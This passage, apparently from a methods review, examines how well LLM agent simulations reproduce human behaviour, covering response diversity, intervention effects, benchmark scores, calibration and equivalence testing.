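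Models' responses often vary too little. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Models almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

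Agents may also fail to act on their differences. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025), agents rated their agreement with statements such as "Remote work is a good idea" from 1 to 5, then discussed the topic in pairs. Another model rated how much each pair agreed by the end, also from 1 to 5. Among agents built on Qwen2.5 7B, pairs with completely opposed opinions still averaged between 3.5 and 3.7, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3.

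Mooney and colleagues estimated that opposed pairs should have averaged 1.8, assuming that opposed agents disagree as strongly as like-minded agents agree. That assumption is doubtful, because polite people also avoid open disagreement, and the study included no human pairs. All seven models tested were small and are now old. Still, the result shows that giving agents opposed opinions doesn't guarantee they will argue.

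### Matching the process

A simulation can match human outcomes for different reasons, so researchers also have to count refusals, questions and repairs, and check where in the conversation they occur. For example, a quarter of human negotiations might fail because somebody refuses the final offer, while a quarter of simulated negotiations fail only because the agents run out of turns. Doubling the number of turns would then produce more deals in the simulation but hardly any more among people. The User-Sim Index includes some counts of this kind, and even the best simulator scored well below the human ceiling on it.

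Asking a model to explain its choices is a poor substitute for counting. A model that imitates a person's choices can imitate their reasons too, so its explanation isn't an independent check. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that some researchers nevertheless treat human-sounding explanations as evidence of a good simulation.

### Responding to an intervention as people do

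People often run simulations to predict the effect of a change, so the most demanding test is to make the same change for real and simulated people and compare their responses. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, used an experiment in which some of 4,003 Americans read that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then played each respondent, using the answers that person had given before the message.

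The message hardly changed people's intention to speak up about the climate (0.007 standard deviations) or the simulated intention (0.028). It raised people's estimates of how much others support climate action by 0.351 standard deviations, but raised the simulated estimates by only 0.065. The simulation therefore looked accurate only on the outcome that the message barely changed. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise the second outcome after seeing the results, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

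They also simulated five-person discussions in which each member knows facts that the others don't. In human groups, adding an AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by 2.9 out of 30. The increase was 1.0 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 played all five members, and the number fell by 1.8 when a Mistral model did. The Sonnet groups mentioned 27.2 facts on average without a facilitator, so adding one could raise the number by 2.8 at most. A simulation that is too smooth can make a useful intervention look much less useful than it is.

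### Direction, size and mixed models

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, February 2026) tests how well simulations do across many experiments. It reconstructs 12 published human studies, including classic work on framing, bargaining and trust, runs them with ten models, and reports two scores.

The Probability Alignment Score measures whether people and models lead to the same conclusion about an effect. If the human data give an effect a probability h of being real and the simulated data give it a probability a, the basic score is

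h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

For example, if h is 0.99 and a is 0.20, the score is about 0.21. The full version also distinguishes positive from negative effects, so a reversed effect scores close to zero. The second score, the Effect Consistency Score, compares effect sizes and reaches 1 only if they match exactly.

The models' best scores were 0.53 for conclusions and 0.265 for sizes. The score for sizes is far below the 0.93 or so that a perfect simulation would get, given the sampling error in the original studies. The models' conclusions matched the human ones least often in strategic games, which are the studies closest to interaction (0.34, against 0.46 in social psychology).

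In its May 2026 study, the team revised the scoring and kept only the 45 hypotheses that later human research had supported. It also estimated the score an exact repeat of each human study would get.

| Score | Best simulation | Repeat of the human studies |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 0.589 | 0.848 |
| Same size of effect | 0.292 | 0.972 |

The simulations reproduced the direction of effects more often than their size, but neither reliably. When people showed an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of those with the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. About a quarter of the simulated effects therefore matched the human ones in both direction and approximate size.

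Simulations can exaggerate an effect when their participants' answers vary too little. In one example, participants read about a company chairman who knowingly causes a side effect. In the human study, 82% called the side effect intentional when it was harmful and 23% when it was helpful. The median figures for the simulations were 95.7% and 0%. The simulations reproduced the direction of the effect, but their participants were nearly unanimous where people disagreed.

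The two studies differ on whether mixing models helps. In February, Liu and colleagues drew one of the ten models at random for each trial, and the mixture scored between 0.27 and 0.37 for conclusions, below the single-model average of 0.40. In May, Liu and colleagues drew a model for each simulated participant instead. This mixture scored 0.522, better than nine of the ten single models, though its average lead was not quite statistically significant.

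Changing models between trials may have made individual participants inconsistent, but the scoring also changed, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. Even the better mixture was far below the 0.848 expected from repeating the human studies. In the group experiments described earlier, mixing models didn't make conversations more varied or coordination faster.

The ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, are weaker than the best current models, although the larger of the ten did no better than the smaller. None of the 12 studies involved free conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about how realistically agents interact.

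### How much a simulation can claim

Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should limit their claims when a simulation has limited diversity. If only the averages match those of the real group, researchers can describe broad patterns, but they should be cautious about exact proportions and should not draw conclusions from individual agents' decisions. If the averages are wrong too, the simulation may not be informative about the real group.

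How much diversity a simulation needs depends on the question. In a classic model by Thomas Schelling, neighbourhoods become segregated even when everyone follows the same simple rule. Polarisation and sudden shifts in opinion depend much more on differences between people. In the review by Wu and colleagues, nine studies addressed questions that required high diversity, but only four of them checked both the average and the spread against human evidence. A simulation also needs the right spread to estimate how often negotiators deadlock.

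Anthis and colleagues give the strongest reply. They accept that simulations lack diversity and are often too agreeable, but consider these problems solvable. Most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies. In a more thorough attempt, researchers gave models transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 people. The models predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues also argue that simulations are already useful for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

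That is a good argument for simulations whose results people will later test, but a weaker one for a product test that nobody checks against real customers. The interview study also measured individual answers rather than how people interact.

Hullman and colleagues similarly distinguish exploring ideas from confirming them. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model that reproduces known effects may therefore still be wrong about a new one. To confirm an idea, they recommend calibration, which uses a smaller set of human results to correct a larger set of simulated ones.

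Suppose simulated pairs agree in 80% of 10,000 negotiations. Researchers pick 300 at random and have people negotiate them. The people agree in 65% of the 300, while the simulated pairs agreed in 79%. The simulation was 14 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 66%. The simulated results make this estimate more precise only if they help predict which human negotiations fail.

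Calibrating a model's predictions against human results can make them much more accurate. Shao and colleagues re-analysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. The raw predictions had a mean squared error only 10% lower than predicting no effect every time. After they rescaled each prediction using the human results of the other experiments, the error was 66% lower.

### Testing whether the gap is tolerable

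A small study can easily miss a large difference between simulated and human results, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two match. Researchers can check for a match with an equivalence test. They first decide how large a gap they can tolerate, then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap. They accept the simulation as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the tolerated range. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range.

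In a hypothetical example, human pairs agree 70% of the time, simulated pairs agree 74% of the time, and a gap of up to 10 percentage points in either direction is acceptable.

| Pairs of each kind | 90% interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −11 to 19 points | No | No |
| 2,000 | 2 to 6 points | Yes | Yes |

With 50 pairs of each kind, the simulation could be 19 points too smooth without the difference being statistically significant. With 2,000 pairs of each kind, the simulation clearly differs from people, but by an amount the researchers had already decided to accept.

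In a second climate experiment, Shao and colleagues showed neither a significant difference between the simulation and people nor equivalence. They compared how strongly the message's effect depended on earlier misconceptions. The gap was −0.068, which was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), but its 90% interval ran from −0.118 to −0.018, beyond the tolerated 0.10.

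The tolerated gap should depend on the decision at stake. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead sets it as a fraction of how much people differ from one another. This avoids an arbitrary number but makes the test very lenient when people differ a lot. Choosing the gap after seeing the data defeats the purpose of setting one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses limits calculated afterwards only to state which differences the data rule out.

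An equivalence test should also reject a simulation that outperforms people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) compared two kinds of test for models that replace human labellers. A test that only checked whether the model was good enough passed better-than-human models 98.4% of the time, while an equivalence test passed them 3.0% of the time. Simulated customers or negotiators should be judged with an equivalence test, because a simulation that is unusually skilled is also unrealistic.

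Researchers need many human participants to show that simulated pairs reach agreement about as often as human pairs. If both kinds of pair agree 70% of the time and the tolerated gap is 10 percentage points, researchers need about 360 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test. Even with unlimited simulated pairs, they would still need about 180 human pairs, because the human rate remains uncertain.

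A test is too easy to pass if the intervention barely affects people, because a simulation that never responds to anything will look equivalent. GPT-4 predicted 156 comparisons in the 70 survey experiments, and 58 of its predictions passed with a tolerance of 0.20 standard deviations, but 42 of those would also have passed if it had always predicted no effect. The other 16 are better evidence, since Shao and colleagues expected only one or two such passes from a simulation that never responded.

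Unrealistic agents can also pass a test of smoothness if people almost always agree on the task. If 95% of human pairs reach agreement and the test allows a 10-point difference between human and agent pairs, agents that agree to everything will pass, given enough data. Researchers should therefore choose tasks on which people often fail to agree.
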